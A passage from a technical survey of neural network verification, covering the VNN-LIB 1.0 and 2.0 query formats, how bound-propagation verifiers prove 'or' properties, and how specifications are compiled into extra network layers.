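The most likely explanation is that Roy and colleagues describe the syntax that version 1.0 borrowed from SMT-LIB, while Ladner and colleagues describe what competing tools could read. Alberti and colleagues' formula also fits Ladner and colleagues' description, apart from the missing "or". Each of its constraints compares a variable with a constant or one output with another, and none contains a sum.

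### What most parsers read

Put together, these accounts give a fairly clear common subset. A query that nearly every VNN-COMP tool can read has

- a box of inputs, or several boxes joined by "or";
- an output condition that is an "or" of "and"s;
- comparisons of an output with a constant, or of one output with another.

A program can store such a query without keeping any logical formula. It needs only a list of boxes and, for each box, a list of systems of inequalities Ay ≤ b, where y is the vector of outputs. A violation is an output vector that satisfies at least one system in full. For Property 3 there is one system, with four rows. The row for Y_0 ≤ Y_1 is

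(1, −1, 0, 0, 0) · y ≤ 0

Property 8 has three systems of two rows each. Written this way, the problem is whether the network can reach any of a few regions of output space, so people call it the reachability format.

Much of this uniformity came from shared code. Stan Bak, a VNN-COMP organiser, wrote an example parser for the competition. David Shriver, first author of DNNV, later published a Python package, *vnnlib*, which accepts everything Bak's parser accepts and more, but compiles queries into the same form. The 2025 VNN-COMP website pointed entrants to Shriver's package and to CoCoNet. A tool that uses such a parser may accept more freely written files, but its verification code still receives the compiled form.

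An author can fit any nesting of "and" and "or" over these comparisons into this form by multiplying it out, as with Marabou's disjunctions, provided the result doesn't get too long. This doesn't work for sums and products. For example, X_0 + X_1 ≤ 1 can't be rewritten as a finite list of boxes.

### Incompatible readings of the same file

Without a grammar, each team wrote its own parser or adapted someone else's, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in the syntax the tools accept. Some of these differences come from the descriptions of version 1.0.

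Descriptions of VNN-LIB differ, for example, on how to name variables. Demarchi and colleagues require each name in the property to match the identifier of the corresponding tensor (array of numbers) in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which names beginning with X are inputs and names beginning with Y are outputs, whatever the model file calls them. If an ONNX model names its input "image", no query can satisfy both rules.

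Demarchi and colleagues let a specification refer to an element of an image either by its row and column or by a single number. They say that these numbers follow row-major order, which counts along each row before moving to the next. However, the formula they print multiplies each index by the sizes of the dimensions before it, which counts down each column instead. In an array with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 (counting from zero) is number 1 in row-major order, but the formula gives 2. This is probably a mistake, but a parser that followed the formula would place bounds on the wrong pixels without giving an error message.

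A more serious ambiguity concerns what the file describes. In VNN-COMP it describes a counterexample, but Demarchi and colleagues write about safe zones. In their worked example, a cruise controller's suggested acceleration y₀ must satisfy −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1 for all speeds and distances in a given box. If someone copied these inequalities into a file unchanged, a competition tool would look for an input whose acceleration lies inside the safe range, find one at once, and report a violation.

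The verifier Agate did not support strict inequalities when Shriver submitted it in 2026, so it could not accept Y_0 > Y_1, the negation of Y_0 ≤ Y_1. Writing Y_0 ≥ Y_1 instead makes ties count as violations. A proof of the modified query still proves the original property, but a counterexample may be a tie that the property allows.

A similar gap exists for networks. Demarchi and colleagues list 21 ONNX operators that version 1.0 supports, and they leave residual and recurrent networks for later. Two years later, Alberti and colleagues counted 193 operators in ONNX. VNN-COMP includes residual networks and vision transformers, so the written standard was narrower than practice in the networks it covered, but broader in its treatment of constraints.

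### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, together with parsing libraries for C++, Python and Julia. A 2.0 query begins with the format's version number, then introduces one or more networks, and only then makes assertions. The following example leaves out the version line and the bounds on the inputs:

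```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

Here f and g are two copies of one network with two inputs and one output. The numbers in square brackets after a type give the array's size, and A[0] is its first element. A solution is a pair of inputs with the same second coordinate, where raising the first coordinate lowers the output. If no solution exists, the network is monotonic in its first input. Version 2.0 can therefore express this relational property without a merged model file.

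The line with `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same graph structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Neither keyword changes which inputs satisfy the assertions. Roy and colleagues included them so that a solver can reuse deductions about one network when it analyses the other. Neither keyword can refer to a declaration that itself contains one of them. This rule prevents circular references without limiting what a specification can express, since the second and third of three equal networks can both refer to the first.

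A network may now have several input and output tensors. Roy and colleagues' example network takes an image and a list of metadata and returns a bounding box and class scores. The solver matches declarations to the model's inputs and outputs by order, so the query doesn't need editing when a new export of the model has different input names.

Queries can also refer to intermediate tensors in a network. `declare-hidden` gives such a tensor a variable name, which the query can then use to assert, for instance, that the tensor's first element is at least 0.5. The query must include the tensor's name from the ONNX file, which again ties the query to one particular export.

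Every declaration states a numeric type. It can be a type that the model format supports, such as `float32`, or the special type `real`, which lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers. Roy and colleagues accept that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the floating-point program. They considered it impractical to exclude the many solvers that work this way, so they require the query's author to allow it explicitly.

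VNN-LIB's type rules make it hard to specify that a network and its quantised version, which stores numbers in fewer bits, must give similar outputs. `isomorphic-to` deliberately lets two networks differ in numeric type for this purpose. But both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not convert between types, so no assertion can directly require outputs of different types to be close. A specification can declare everything as `real`, but then the solver no longer has to account for the rounding that makes the quantised version different.

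### A formal meaning, and the part that remains informal

In version 2.0, a query has an exact mathematical meaning. Given the model files M, it is true when

there are inputs X such that every assertion holds for X and the outputs that M computes from X

Here X contains the combined inputs of all declared networks. The definition depends on what M computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date. They therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which lists what any model format must supply: numeric types, tensors, models, a way to refer to intermediate results, and the function that a model computes. A new ONNX release then changes the network theory but not the query language.

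The whole standard is also written in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. This rules out inconsistencies between the syntax, the type rules and the meaning of a query. The Agda version does not check any verifier, but other researchers could use it to prove that a tool translates or simplifies queries correctly.

VNN-COMP's handling of counterexamples shows why exact meaning matters. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening the constraints can give a solution to a query that has none, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers checked the inputs against the exact bounds and computed the outputs with one fixed release of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes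 ONNX models. If the outputs missed their constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise tools that reported "unsat". Borderline cases therefore still depend on how a particular program on a particular machine computes the outputs, which ONNX does not fully define.

### What version 2.0 leaves out

The assertions contain no quantifiers, so the only quantifier in a query is the implicit "there are inputs X" at the front, which covers all the inputs at once. A user can therefore ask for a pair of inputs that together violate a property, but not for an input x such that every x′ of some kind violates it, as the negation of "for every x there is a suitable x′" requires.

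The Boolean part of the language has "and", "or" and comparisons, but no "not" or "if … then". It can still express both, because every comparison has an opposite and an author can push negations inward by hand. The arithmetic is more limited, since sums, differences and products can express polynomials but not sines, exponentials or division by a variable. In the ml4acopf benchmark, which checks predictions for power grids, the sines and cosines are computed inside the network because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no trigonometric functions. Version 2.0 doesn't have them either.

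Version 2.0 also doesn't make files about images much shorter. VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the competition, has 150,528 inputs, so giving each its own interval takes 301,056 bounds. In version 2.0 a single line declares the whole image, but an assertion can only refer to individual elements, so the file must still state every bound. Daggitt reports that the new parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those of some existing solvers, so such files at least load faster.

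### Which tools read version 2.0?

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first competition to use VNN-LIB 2.0. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks, each available in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to the 1.0 files when they encountered a construct they didn't support. Success in the regular track is therefore only weak evidence that a tool supports version 2.0. It is no evidence that the tool supports the new kinds of query, because all the problems in that track could also be written in version 1.0.

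The four benchmarks that came only in version 2.0 are a better test. Judging by their names, they cover monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, comparison of isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, a nonlinear condition on a cruise controller, and a network with several kinds of input. Each has 50 instances, so they make up 200 of the competition's 3,618. All four were in the extended track, which means fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in the regular one. The format may not be the only reason, since two benchmarks with 1.0 files were also in the extended track.

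Five of the 13 competing tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, n2v, vibecheck and SuperSimple) list all four benchmarks among those they entered. CORA lists only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks, and the other seven tools list none. Those seven include NeuralSAT, the tool closest to the SMT tradition, which entered only the regular track. Marabou did not compete. The developers supplied these lists, and a tool can enter a benchmark without solving any of it, so six is an upper estimate of how many tools could do something useful with the new features.

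PyRAT's developers give the most explicit account of what their tool supports. They extended it to VNN-LIB 2.0, including queries with several inputs and several networks, which it analyses with a method that tracks how the inputs and networks are related. SobolBox reads only version 1.0 and uses Z3 to extract the input bounds from the file.

A tool can also adopt the new syntax without changing what it verifies, by using the official Python parser to convert each query to the reachability format of earlier competitions. The parser's PyPI page, *VNN-LIB Python*, lists this conversion along with functions that simplify linear expressions and multiply a formula out into an "or" of "and"s. The standard allows for partial support of this kind. It defines named fragments of the language, as SMT-LIB does, and a command-line interface through which a tool can report, for example, that it accepts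 only one network per query. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

The table compares VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0 with what most parsers could read before 2.0. "Disputed" marks the arithmetic that version 1.0 included according to Roy and colleagues but lacked according to Ladner and colleagues.

| What the query needs to express | VNN-LIB 1.0 | Common parser subset | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
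| Robustness on a box of inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Violation of a disjunctive property, such as ACAS Xu Property 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Several input boxes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deeper nesting of "and" and "or" | yes | after multiplying out | yes |
| Linear constraints with sums, over inputs, outputs or both | disputed | no | yes |
| Products of variables | disputed | no | yes |
| Sines and exponentials | no | no | no |
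| Conditions on hidden neurons | no | no | yes |
| Several input or output tensors | no | no | yes |
| Several networks, or copies of one | only after merging the model files | only after merging the model files | yes |
| A stated numeric type for the network | no | no | yes |
| Properties of the form "for every x there is an x′" | no | no | no |

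## How does a bound-propagation verifier prove an “or”?

Every tool in VNN-COMP has to accept properties that contain an "or", and Property 3 of ACAS Xu is a routine test case. But bound propagation gives a lower bound for one expression at a time, and an "or" involves several expressions.

The verifier can prove an "and" by proving each part separately, with its own slopes and splits, as it does for robustness. This doesn't work for "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0", because F₁ may be positive at some inputs and F₂ at the rest. Proving F₁ > 0 on the whole box would be enough, but that claim is much stronger than the "or" and often false. In Property 3, for instance, the network might advise a left turn when the intruder is slightly to the right and a right turn when it is slightly to the left. Then none of the four inequalities holds throughout the cone, although the property is true.

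An "or" among the inputs, by contrast, is easy. If the input can lie in either of two boxes, as in Property 6, the verifier checks the property on each.

### Splitting or averaging

Take two expressions in one input:

F₁(x) = x + 0.1 and F₂(x) = −x + 0.1, for x in [−1, 1]

The property "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0" is true because F₁ is positive for x above −0.1 and F₂ is positive for x below 0.1, which together cover every x. But each expression has a minimum of −0.9, so bounding them separately proves neither inequality. Both are linear, so these bounds are already exact and a tighter relaxation would not help.

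One remedy is to split the box at zero. F₁ is at least 0.1 on [0, 1], and F₂ is at least 0.1 on [−1, 0]. Each half has a disjunct that is positive throughout, so the property holds.

The other remedy needs no split. The average of F₁ and F₂ is

(x + 0.1 − x + 0.1)/2 = 0.1

at every input. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at each input one of the expressions is at least 0.1. This works for any number of disjuncts and for unequal weights. If w₁, …, wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

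max(F₁(x), …, Fₖ(x)) ≥ w₁F₁(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x)

so a weighted average that stays positive on the box proves the "or". The right-hand side is a single expression, which is what bound propagation handles natively. For Property 3, it is the score of "clear of conflict" minus a weighted average of the four turn scores. That is a linear combination of the outputs, so the verifier only has to change the last weight matrix.

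In one dimension the average saves a single split. With two inputs it can save hundreds. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1] and

F₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 and F₂ = x₂ − x₁ + 0.01

The average is 0.01 everywhere, and one pass proves the "or". A verifier that tests the disjuncts one at a time has to split the square until each piece has a disjunct that is positive throughout it. On a square with side s on the diagonal, both minima are −s + 0.01, so s must be below 0.01. If the verifier keeps halving both sides, it ends up with 256 squares along the diagonal alone. With more inputs, the boundary between the disjuncts has more dimensions, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

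Without the margin of 0.01, the property becomes "x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₂ ≥ x₁", which is true of any two numbers. An SMT solver proves it at once, because x₁ < x₂ and x₂ < x₁ contradict each other. Splitting the box never proves it, because every square on the diagonal, however small, contains inputs on both sides. Averaging does prove it, because the average of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ is exactly 0, so at least one of them must be 0 or more.

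### Where no average works

Averaging has limits of its own. Consider three disjuncts:

G₁(x) = x − 0.5, G₂(x) = −x − 0.5 and G₃(x) = 0.6 − |x|, for x in [−1, 1]

At least one of G₁, G₂ and G₃ is positive at every input. G₃ covers the inputs within 0.6 of zero, and G₁ and G₂ cover the two ends. The margin is smallest at x = 0.55 and x = −0.55, where the largest of the three is 0.05.

No weights prove this on the whole interval. The weighted sums at the two end points are

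0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ − 0.4w₃ at x = 1

−1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.4w₃ at x = −1

The mean of these two numbers is −0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ − 0.4w₃. Since the weights add up to 1, the mean is at most −0.4, so the weighted sum is negative at one end or the other whatever the weights are.

The culprit is the bend in |x|. If all the disjuncts are linear and at least one of them is positive at every point of a box, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that some weights will prove it. G₃ has a peak in the middle, so the guarantee doesn't apply. After a split at zero it does. On [0, 1], G₃ equals 0.6 − x, and its average with G₁ is

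(x − 0.5 + 0.6 − x)/2 = 0.05

On [−1, 0], the average of G₂ and G₃ is also 0.05. (As a network, |x| is the sum of two ReLUs, and both are stable on each half, so bound propagation gets these numbers exactly.)

Splitting alone would also work here, but it takes longer. The verifier needs a cut somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, where G₁ takes over from G₃, and another on the left. Repeated halving first cuts at 0.5, where G₁ is zero, not positive. It then cuts at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and finishes with five pieces on each side, whereas two pieces are enough with averages.

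### How verifiers find the weights

A verifier can combine the disjuncts before it propagates bounds or afterwards, and the choice affects what it can prove. Take

H₁(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.1 and H₂(x) = 0.3 − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]

If the verifier averages them first, the ReLU cancels and the result is exactly 0.1. If it bounds them separately, it has to replace the ReLU by its lower line in H₁ and by its upper line in H₂. This gives

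H₁ ≥ αx − 0.1 and H₂ ≥ −0.5x − 0.2

At x = 0 both bounds are negative, so no weighted sum of them can be positive on the whole interval. Combining the bounds after propagation takes less compute, though, because the verifier propagates once and can then try any number of weights.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) combine first. Their image classifiers have extra "abstain" classes, which the network can choose when an image appears to have been tampered with. An altered image counts as handled correctly if the network outputs the right label or any abstain class. For each wrong label k, the verifier must therefore prove the disjunction that, at every input, the right label or some abstain class scores at least as high as k.

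Their method puts the weights into the last layer and adjusts them by gradient steps. One version extends β-CROWN by adjusting the weights along with the slopes α and the multipliers β. Any weights give a valid bound, so stopping early can make the bound looser but never wrong. Using several abstain classes instead of one raised the share of images provably handled correctly by more than 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by more than 2% on handwritten digits. Much of this gain may come from the extra classes and from changes in training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the averaging method alone.

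They also tried a more direct comparison on a toy problem with 400 points, using interval bound propagation, a cruder method that tracks only a range for each neuron. With two abstain classes left separate and combined by weights, the method failed on 13 points. An equivalent network that merges the classes in an extra "max" layer left 21 points unproved. (Such layers are a general way to encode Boolean structure, and the next section takes them up.)

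*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) uses the same principle to describe the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. It merges the output constraints into the network's last linear layer and gives each one a non-negative multiplier that serves as a weight.

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the bounds afterwards. It is a solver for general optimisation problems with nonlinear constraints, built on linear bound propagation, and it must detect boxes in which no point satisfies all the constraints. This is the same task as proving an "or", because a counterexample to "F₁ > 0 or … or Fₖ > 0" is a point where F₁ ≤ 0, …, Fₖ ≤ 0 all hold.

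GEAR first checks whether the linear bound of a single constraint is positive on the whole box, which requires no weights. If the constraints contradict each other only jointly, it needs a weighted sum of them. For the boxes with the lowest bounds, GEAR solves a linear program that minimises the largest violation, takes the weights from the dual solution, and checks the weighted sum on the GPU. The linear program runs on the CPU and is presumably too slow to run for every box.

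### Clipping the box

A verifier can also use the disjuncts to shrink the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. Any counterexample must satisfy F₁ ≤ 0, so it must also satisfy a₁x + b₁ ≤ 0, where a₁x + b₁ is the linear lower bound of F₁. The verifier can discard the part of the box where a₁x + b₁ > 0 and do the same with every other disjunct. If nothing remains, there is no counterexample.

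Clipping immediately proves that at least one of x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1 is positive, because a counterexample would need both x ≤ −0.1 and x ≥ 0.1, which is impossible.

It also proves the example that no weighted average could prove. G₁ ≤ 0 requires x ≤ 0.5, and G₂ ≤ 0 requires x ≥ −0.5, which leaves the box [−0.5, 0.5]. On this smaller box G₃ is at least 0.1, and bound propagation finds exactly this bound because the upper lines of the two ReLUs now add up to 0.5. The verifier has used G₁ and G₂ to discard the region where G₃ fails, without splitting anything.

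On the diagonal example, clipping with one constraint at a time takes only 0.01 off each side of the square per round, so it would need about a hundred rounds. Combining the constraints works much better. Zhou and colleagues also show how to find the exact minimum of a linear function over the part of a box that satisfies one linear constraint, by choosing the best value of a single multiplier. Here the minimum of F₁ over the points where F₂ ≤ 0 is 0.02, so F₁ is positive wherever F₂ is not, which proves the "or".

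With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the paper's comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for a similarly accurate result, even when limited to ten steps. The paper reports that clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. That figure covers constraints from neuron splits as well as from the property, so the reduction cannot be attributed to disjunctions alone.

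### How α,β-CROWN handles a Boolean formula

The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how α,β-CROWN handles any mixture of "and" and "or". The formula must first be in conjunctive normal form, which is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of inequalities. Every Boolean combination of inequalities can be written this way.

The verifier treats the disjuncts of a clause as the entries of one vector. If the clause is "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0 or F₃ > 0", it computes lower bounds for all three entries together. The clause is proved on a box as soon as any of the three bounds is positive. Different boxes may rely on different entries, so branch and bound handles the cases without choosing a disjunct in advance.

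Each clause becomes a separate item on the stack, the verifier's list of boxes still to prove. With three clauses, the stack starts with three items, all covering the original box. The property holds once branch and bound has emptied the stack.

A stability condition from the tutorial shows the conversion at work. It concerns a controlled system with a function V that measures something like energy, and a threshold ρ. At every state x in a box B, it requires

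(V decreases fast enough and the next state lies in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

The last disjunct, V(x) ≥ ρ, exempts states with high energy. (Conditions that apply only in part of the box come up again under nonlinear properties.) With two state variables, "the next state lies in B" consists of four inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each variable. Together with the other inequality in the bracket, that makes five, joined by "and". Attaching "or V(x) ≥ ρ" to each one gives conjunctive normal form, with five clauses of two disjuncts each. The vector for each clause therefore has two entries, and the stack starts with five items.

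The test that Li and colleagues describe checks one entry at a time, which is equivalent to trying only the weighted averages that put all the weight on a single disjunct. On its own, it would have the problem on the diagonal described above. Clipping at least partly makes up for this by letting one disjunct restrict the region where another has to be positive.

Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can in principle handle many of the same problems as an SMT solver for real numbers, such as dReal, and scales much better. They are its developers, but their claim about what it can handle seems right for "and" and "or", because the procedure doesn't limit how a formula combines its inequalities.

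### What other verifiers do

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) collects the developers' descriptions of the seven tools that finished. The tools differ in how they represent what the network can output, which affects how naturally they handle an "or".

nnenum and NNV use star sets, which describe a set of possible outputs by a linear map and a list of linear inequalities. Such a tool can add all the inequalities of a violation to the list and let a linear programming solver decide whether they are compatible. For Property 3, this means four more rows. The solver then takes all four disjuncts into account together, and whenever it reports a contradiction, its dual solution contains the weights that prove it. The user never sees them. The price is a linear program for each set, where bound propagation needs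 only a few matrix products.

CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that take less computation to propagate through a network. CORA also uses the specification to progressively tighten its enclosure of the set of unsafe inputs, a method similar to clipping.

NeuralSAT finished second in the competition, behind α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's SMT-style clause learning could in principle help with complicated Boolean properties, but the ranking is not evidence that it does, because the competition's formulas are already expanded and most of the difficulty comes from the networks.

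### The cost of normal forms

Conjunctive normal form has been short in the examples so far, but it can get very long. Suppose a drone's predicted position must lie in one of five safe zones, each a box in three dimensions. Each zone has six limits, so the property is an "or" of five "and"s with six inequalities each. Each clause of its conjunctive normal form takes one inequality from each zone, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 clauses.

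The same thing happens to the query. The negated property joins five clauses with "and", and each clause is an "or" of six inequalities. Competition tools accept an "or" of "and"s (disjunctive normal form), and converting the property to that form creates a separate case for every way of choosing one inequality from each clause. In general, k clauses with m disjuncts each expand to mᵏ cases, so ten clauses with four disjuncts each give more than a million.

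Some properties have a much shorter form that multiplying out doesn't reveal. Property 8 of ACAS Xu, for example, needs three cases instead of 16. The difference is larger with abstain classes. Baharlouei and colleagues recommend as many abstain classes as ordinary ones, so a classifier with ten labels has 20 classes, of which 11 are acceptable for a given image. Multiplying out "the right label scores highest, or the first abstain class scores highest, or …" gives 19¹¹ cases, more than 10¹⁴. The shorter form requires each of the nine wrong labels to score lower than some acceptable class, which gives nine cases.

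A compiler won't necessarily find the short form. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey) presents the algorithm Vehicle uses to translate its specifications. For an "or" in the query, the compiler joins two lists of subproblems end to end. For an "and", it pairs every item of one list with every item of the other, which can make the list grow exponentially. It then merges items it can treat alike, and a single item may still contain an "or".

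Their compiler turned the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. By the count in the table for Reluplex, the ten properties need 29 conjunctive queries if Property 8 counts as three and 42 if it counts as 16. So the compiler appears to have expanded Property 8 into all 16 queries, which makes no noticeable difference for a property of this size.

An SMT solver works through the five clauses of the drone query one choice at a time, without multiplying them out. If the network can never exceed the upper height limit of the first zone, the solver derives this once and drops the 6⁴ = 1,296 cases in which it would. For nested formulas, the solver can name subformulas with new Boolean variables, which keeps the list of clauses roughly as long as the original formula. In the worst case it still has to go through exponentially many combinations, but it often goes through far fewer.

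Bound propagation doesn't need the expansion either. The 7,776 clauses contain only 30 different inequalities. A verifier could bound these 30 expressions on a box, mark the inequalities that are certain to hold there, and finish verifying the box if all six inequalities of some zone are marked. This proves as much on that box as checking every clause for a positive entry, because if every zone had an unmarked inequality, the clause made up of those five would fail. The expanded form has an advantage only when the verifier uses weighted averages or clipping, because the verifier can then combine the disjuncts of each clause differently. The exponential work therefore comes mainly from the format in which tools exchange formulas, and less from the bounding.

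How much this matters in practice is hard to say, because measurements are scarce. Daggitt and colleagues leave the growth caused by disjunctions out of their analysis of compilation time because, they argue, solving exponentially many queries would take far longer than producing them. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Reluplex's running times on ACAS Xu didn't rise with the complexity of the Boolean structure, but no property there needs more than 16 cases. A proper test would compare a solver that handles the clauses lazily with a verifier that receives the expanded formula, adding safe zones one by one while keeping the network and the input box fixed.

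## How are specifications turned into extra network layers?

Extra layers can compute a Boolean formula inside the network, which avoids multiplying it out. The drone property with five safe zones has 7,776 clauses in conjunctive normal form, but 29 extra ReLUs are enough to compute it. They turn the predicted position into a single number that is positive inside a safe zone and negative outside all of them. The verifier then has to prove only that this number is positive for every input in a box.

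In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) describe this construction for any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs. They needed a common form of problem to compare SMT-based verifiers with optimisation methods. Restating every property as a question about the minimum of one output let them present Reluplex and Planet as special cases of branch and bound.

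### From formula to layers

The construction replaces each part of the property with a number whose sign gives its truth value:

| Part of the property | Number that replaces it |
|---|---|
| c·y > b | c·y − b |
| A or B | max(A, B) |
| A and B | min(A, B) |
| not A | −A |
| if A then B | max(−A, B) |

The first row is an ordinary linear layer with weights c and bias −b. The other rows work because the larger of two numbers is positive when at least one of them is, and the smaller is positive only when both are.

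Zhou and colleagues give an example with three outputs, where y₀ must exceed both y₁ and y₂. A linear layer computes y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂, and a pooling layer takes the minimum of the two. For the weaker property that y₀ exceeds at least one of the others, the pooling layer takes the maximum. To require a margin of m, the linear layer adds a bias of −m to each difference.

If a verifier supports only ReLUs, these identities supply the rest:

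max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

Taking the maximum or minimum of k numbers, one pair at a time, requires k − 1 ReLUs. In the drone example, each zone has six limits, so its minimum requires five ReLUs. The five zones together require 25, and the maximum over the zones requires four more.

In networks where every hidden neuron passes through a ReLU, negative values of the term b would be replaced with zero. Bunel and colleagues avoid this by carrying b through as ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a precomputed lower bound on b. Since b − l is never negative, the ReLU doesn't change it. Ehlers objects that simulating a maximum this way takes many more nodes. His verifier, Planet, supports maxima directly and can split on which input is the largest.

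Bunel and colleagues say that the rewriting doesn't make a problem easier to solve. It lets one procedure handle a property with several "or"s, where earlier work ran separate queries, but the separate cases can reappear during the search. The drone property's 29 ReLUs have up to 2²⁹ combinations of active and inactive states, about 537 million, far more than 7,776. A verifier will usually need to check only a small fraction of them, but this isn't guaranteed.

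### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The sign of the output shows whether the property holds, except when the output is exactly 0. If every comparison is strict, the verifier must prove that the output is greater than 0. If none is strict, it must prove that the output is at least 0. A mix of strict and non-strict comparisons can't be expressed exactly. For example, the output for "a > 0 or b ≥ 0" is max(a, b), which is 0 both when a = 0 and b = −1, where the property is false, and when a = −1 and b = 0, where it is true.

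DNNV, the framework that translates properties between verifiers, first removes strict inequalities. It replaces "v < b" with "v ≤ b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that the real numbers include no largest number below b. A verifier that treats the network as a function on real numbers could therefore miss a violation between b′ and b. The gap is tiny, and when b is zero, as in any comparison of two outputs, b′ is about −1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ in single precision. Some processors round numbers that small to zero in their fastest settings, which would make ties count as violations.

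### Layers before the input

A layer can also go in front of the network, where it maps a box onto the input set that the user has in mind. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use such a prefix so that every problem has the same input set, the unit cube. If the original input xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the prefix computes

xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)zᵢ, for zᵢ in [0, 1]

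A prefix layer helps when a network takes scaled inputs. One of DNNV's examples uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network takes each pixel's brightness minus 0.286, divided by 0.353, so its inputs run from −0.81 to 2.02. With the prefix x = 2.83z − 0.81, the new input z is the ordinary brightness from 0 to 1. The scaling is then part of the file that the verifier reads, unlike in the ACAS Xu queries.

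A prefix with fewer inputs than the network can tie the network's inputs together. If x₀ and x₁ are two images, the layer

x = x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀), for t in [0, 1]

produces exactly the images on the line between them. One published benchmark asks whether a classifier gives the right answer along part of such a line, from an original image to a manipulated copy. DNNF, the program that implements the reduction by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, can't read it, because the program takes only boxes of pixels. As a prefix with the single input t, the set is an interval. Brightening works the same way, with one number added to every pixel. The driving networks in their study have 30,000 inputs, which rules out splitting the input box, but a brightness property has only one number to split.

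A linear prefix can't produce every polytope. The image of a box under a linear layer is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't be a triangle such as x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. For such polytopes, the reduction starts from the smallest surrounding box and sends a copy of the inputs to the end of the network. A neuron there computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive for points of the box outside the triangle, and the property is defined to hold automatically at those points.

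### The clothing example in full

The DNNV paper illustrates its reduction with the clothing property, which requires that an image classified as "coat" not score lower for "pullover" than for "sneaker". DNNV appends layers, called a suffix, to the network to turn this into a robustness property that MIPVerify accepts. For a Fashion-MNIST network, which has ten classes, the steps are as follows.

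DNNV first negates the property. A violation is an image for which "coat" scores at least as high as each of the nine other classes and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". These are ten inequalities joined by "and". DNNV moves the variables to the left and removes the strict inequality:

yᵢ − y_coat ≤ 0, for each of the nine other classes i

y_pullover − y_sneaker ≤ −δ

Here δ is the smallest positive number available. Each inequality then becomes a neuron that is zero if the inequality holds and positive if it doesn't:

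hᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ − y_coat), for each of the nine other classes i

h₁₀ = ReLU(y_pullover − y_sneaker + δ)

The last layer has two outputs. N₀ is the sum of all ten neurons, and N₁ is always 0. An image violates the property exactly when all ten inequalities hold, which means N₀ is also 0. The table shows this for three made-up images. It leaves out δ and gives the other six classes a score of 0.

| Coat | Shirt | Pullover | Sneaker | N₀ | Meaning |
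|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | the answer is "coat" and the property holds |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | the answer is "coat" and the property fails |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | the answer is "shirt", so the property doesn't apply |

With the brightness prefix in front, the remaining query is whether

N₀(z) > N₁(z) for all z in [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴

This is a robustness property that MIPVerify can check. The classifier has two classes, "no violation" and "violation", and must output "no violation" for every image in the cube, meaning every image whose pixels are within 0.5 of a uniform grey.

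The suffix's sum of ReLUs, like the output of Bunel and colleagues' max tree, is positive exactly when the largest of the ten differences is. One way the two methods differ is that DNNV builds a separate network for every alternative in the negated property. The clothing property needs only one network, but the drone property would need 7,776.

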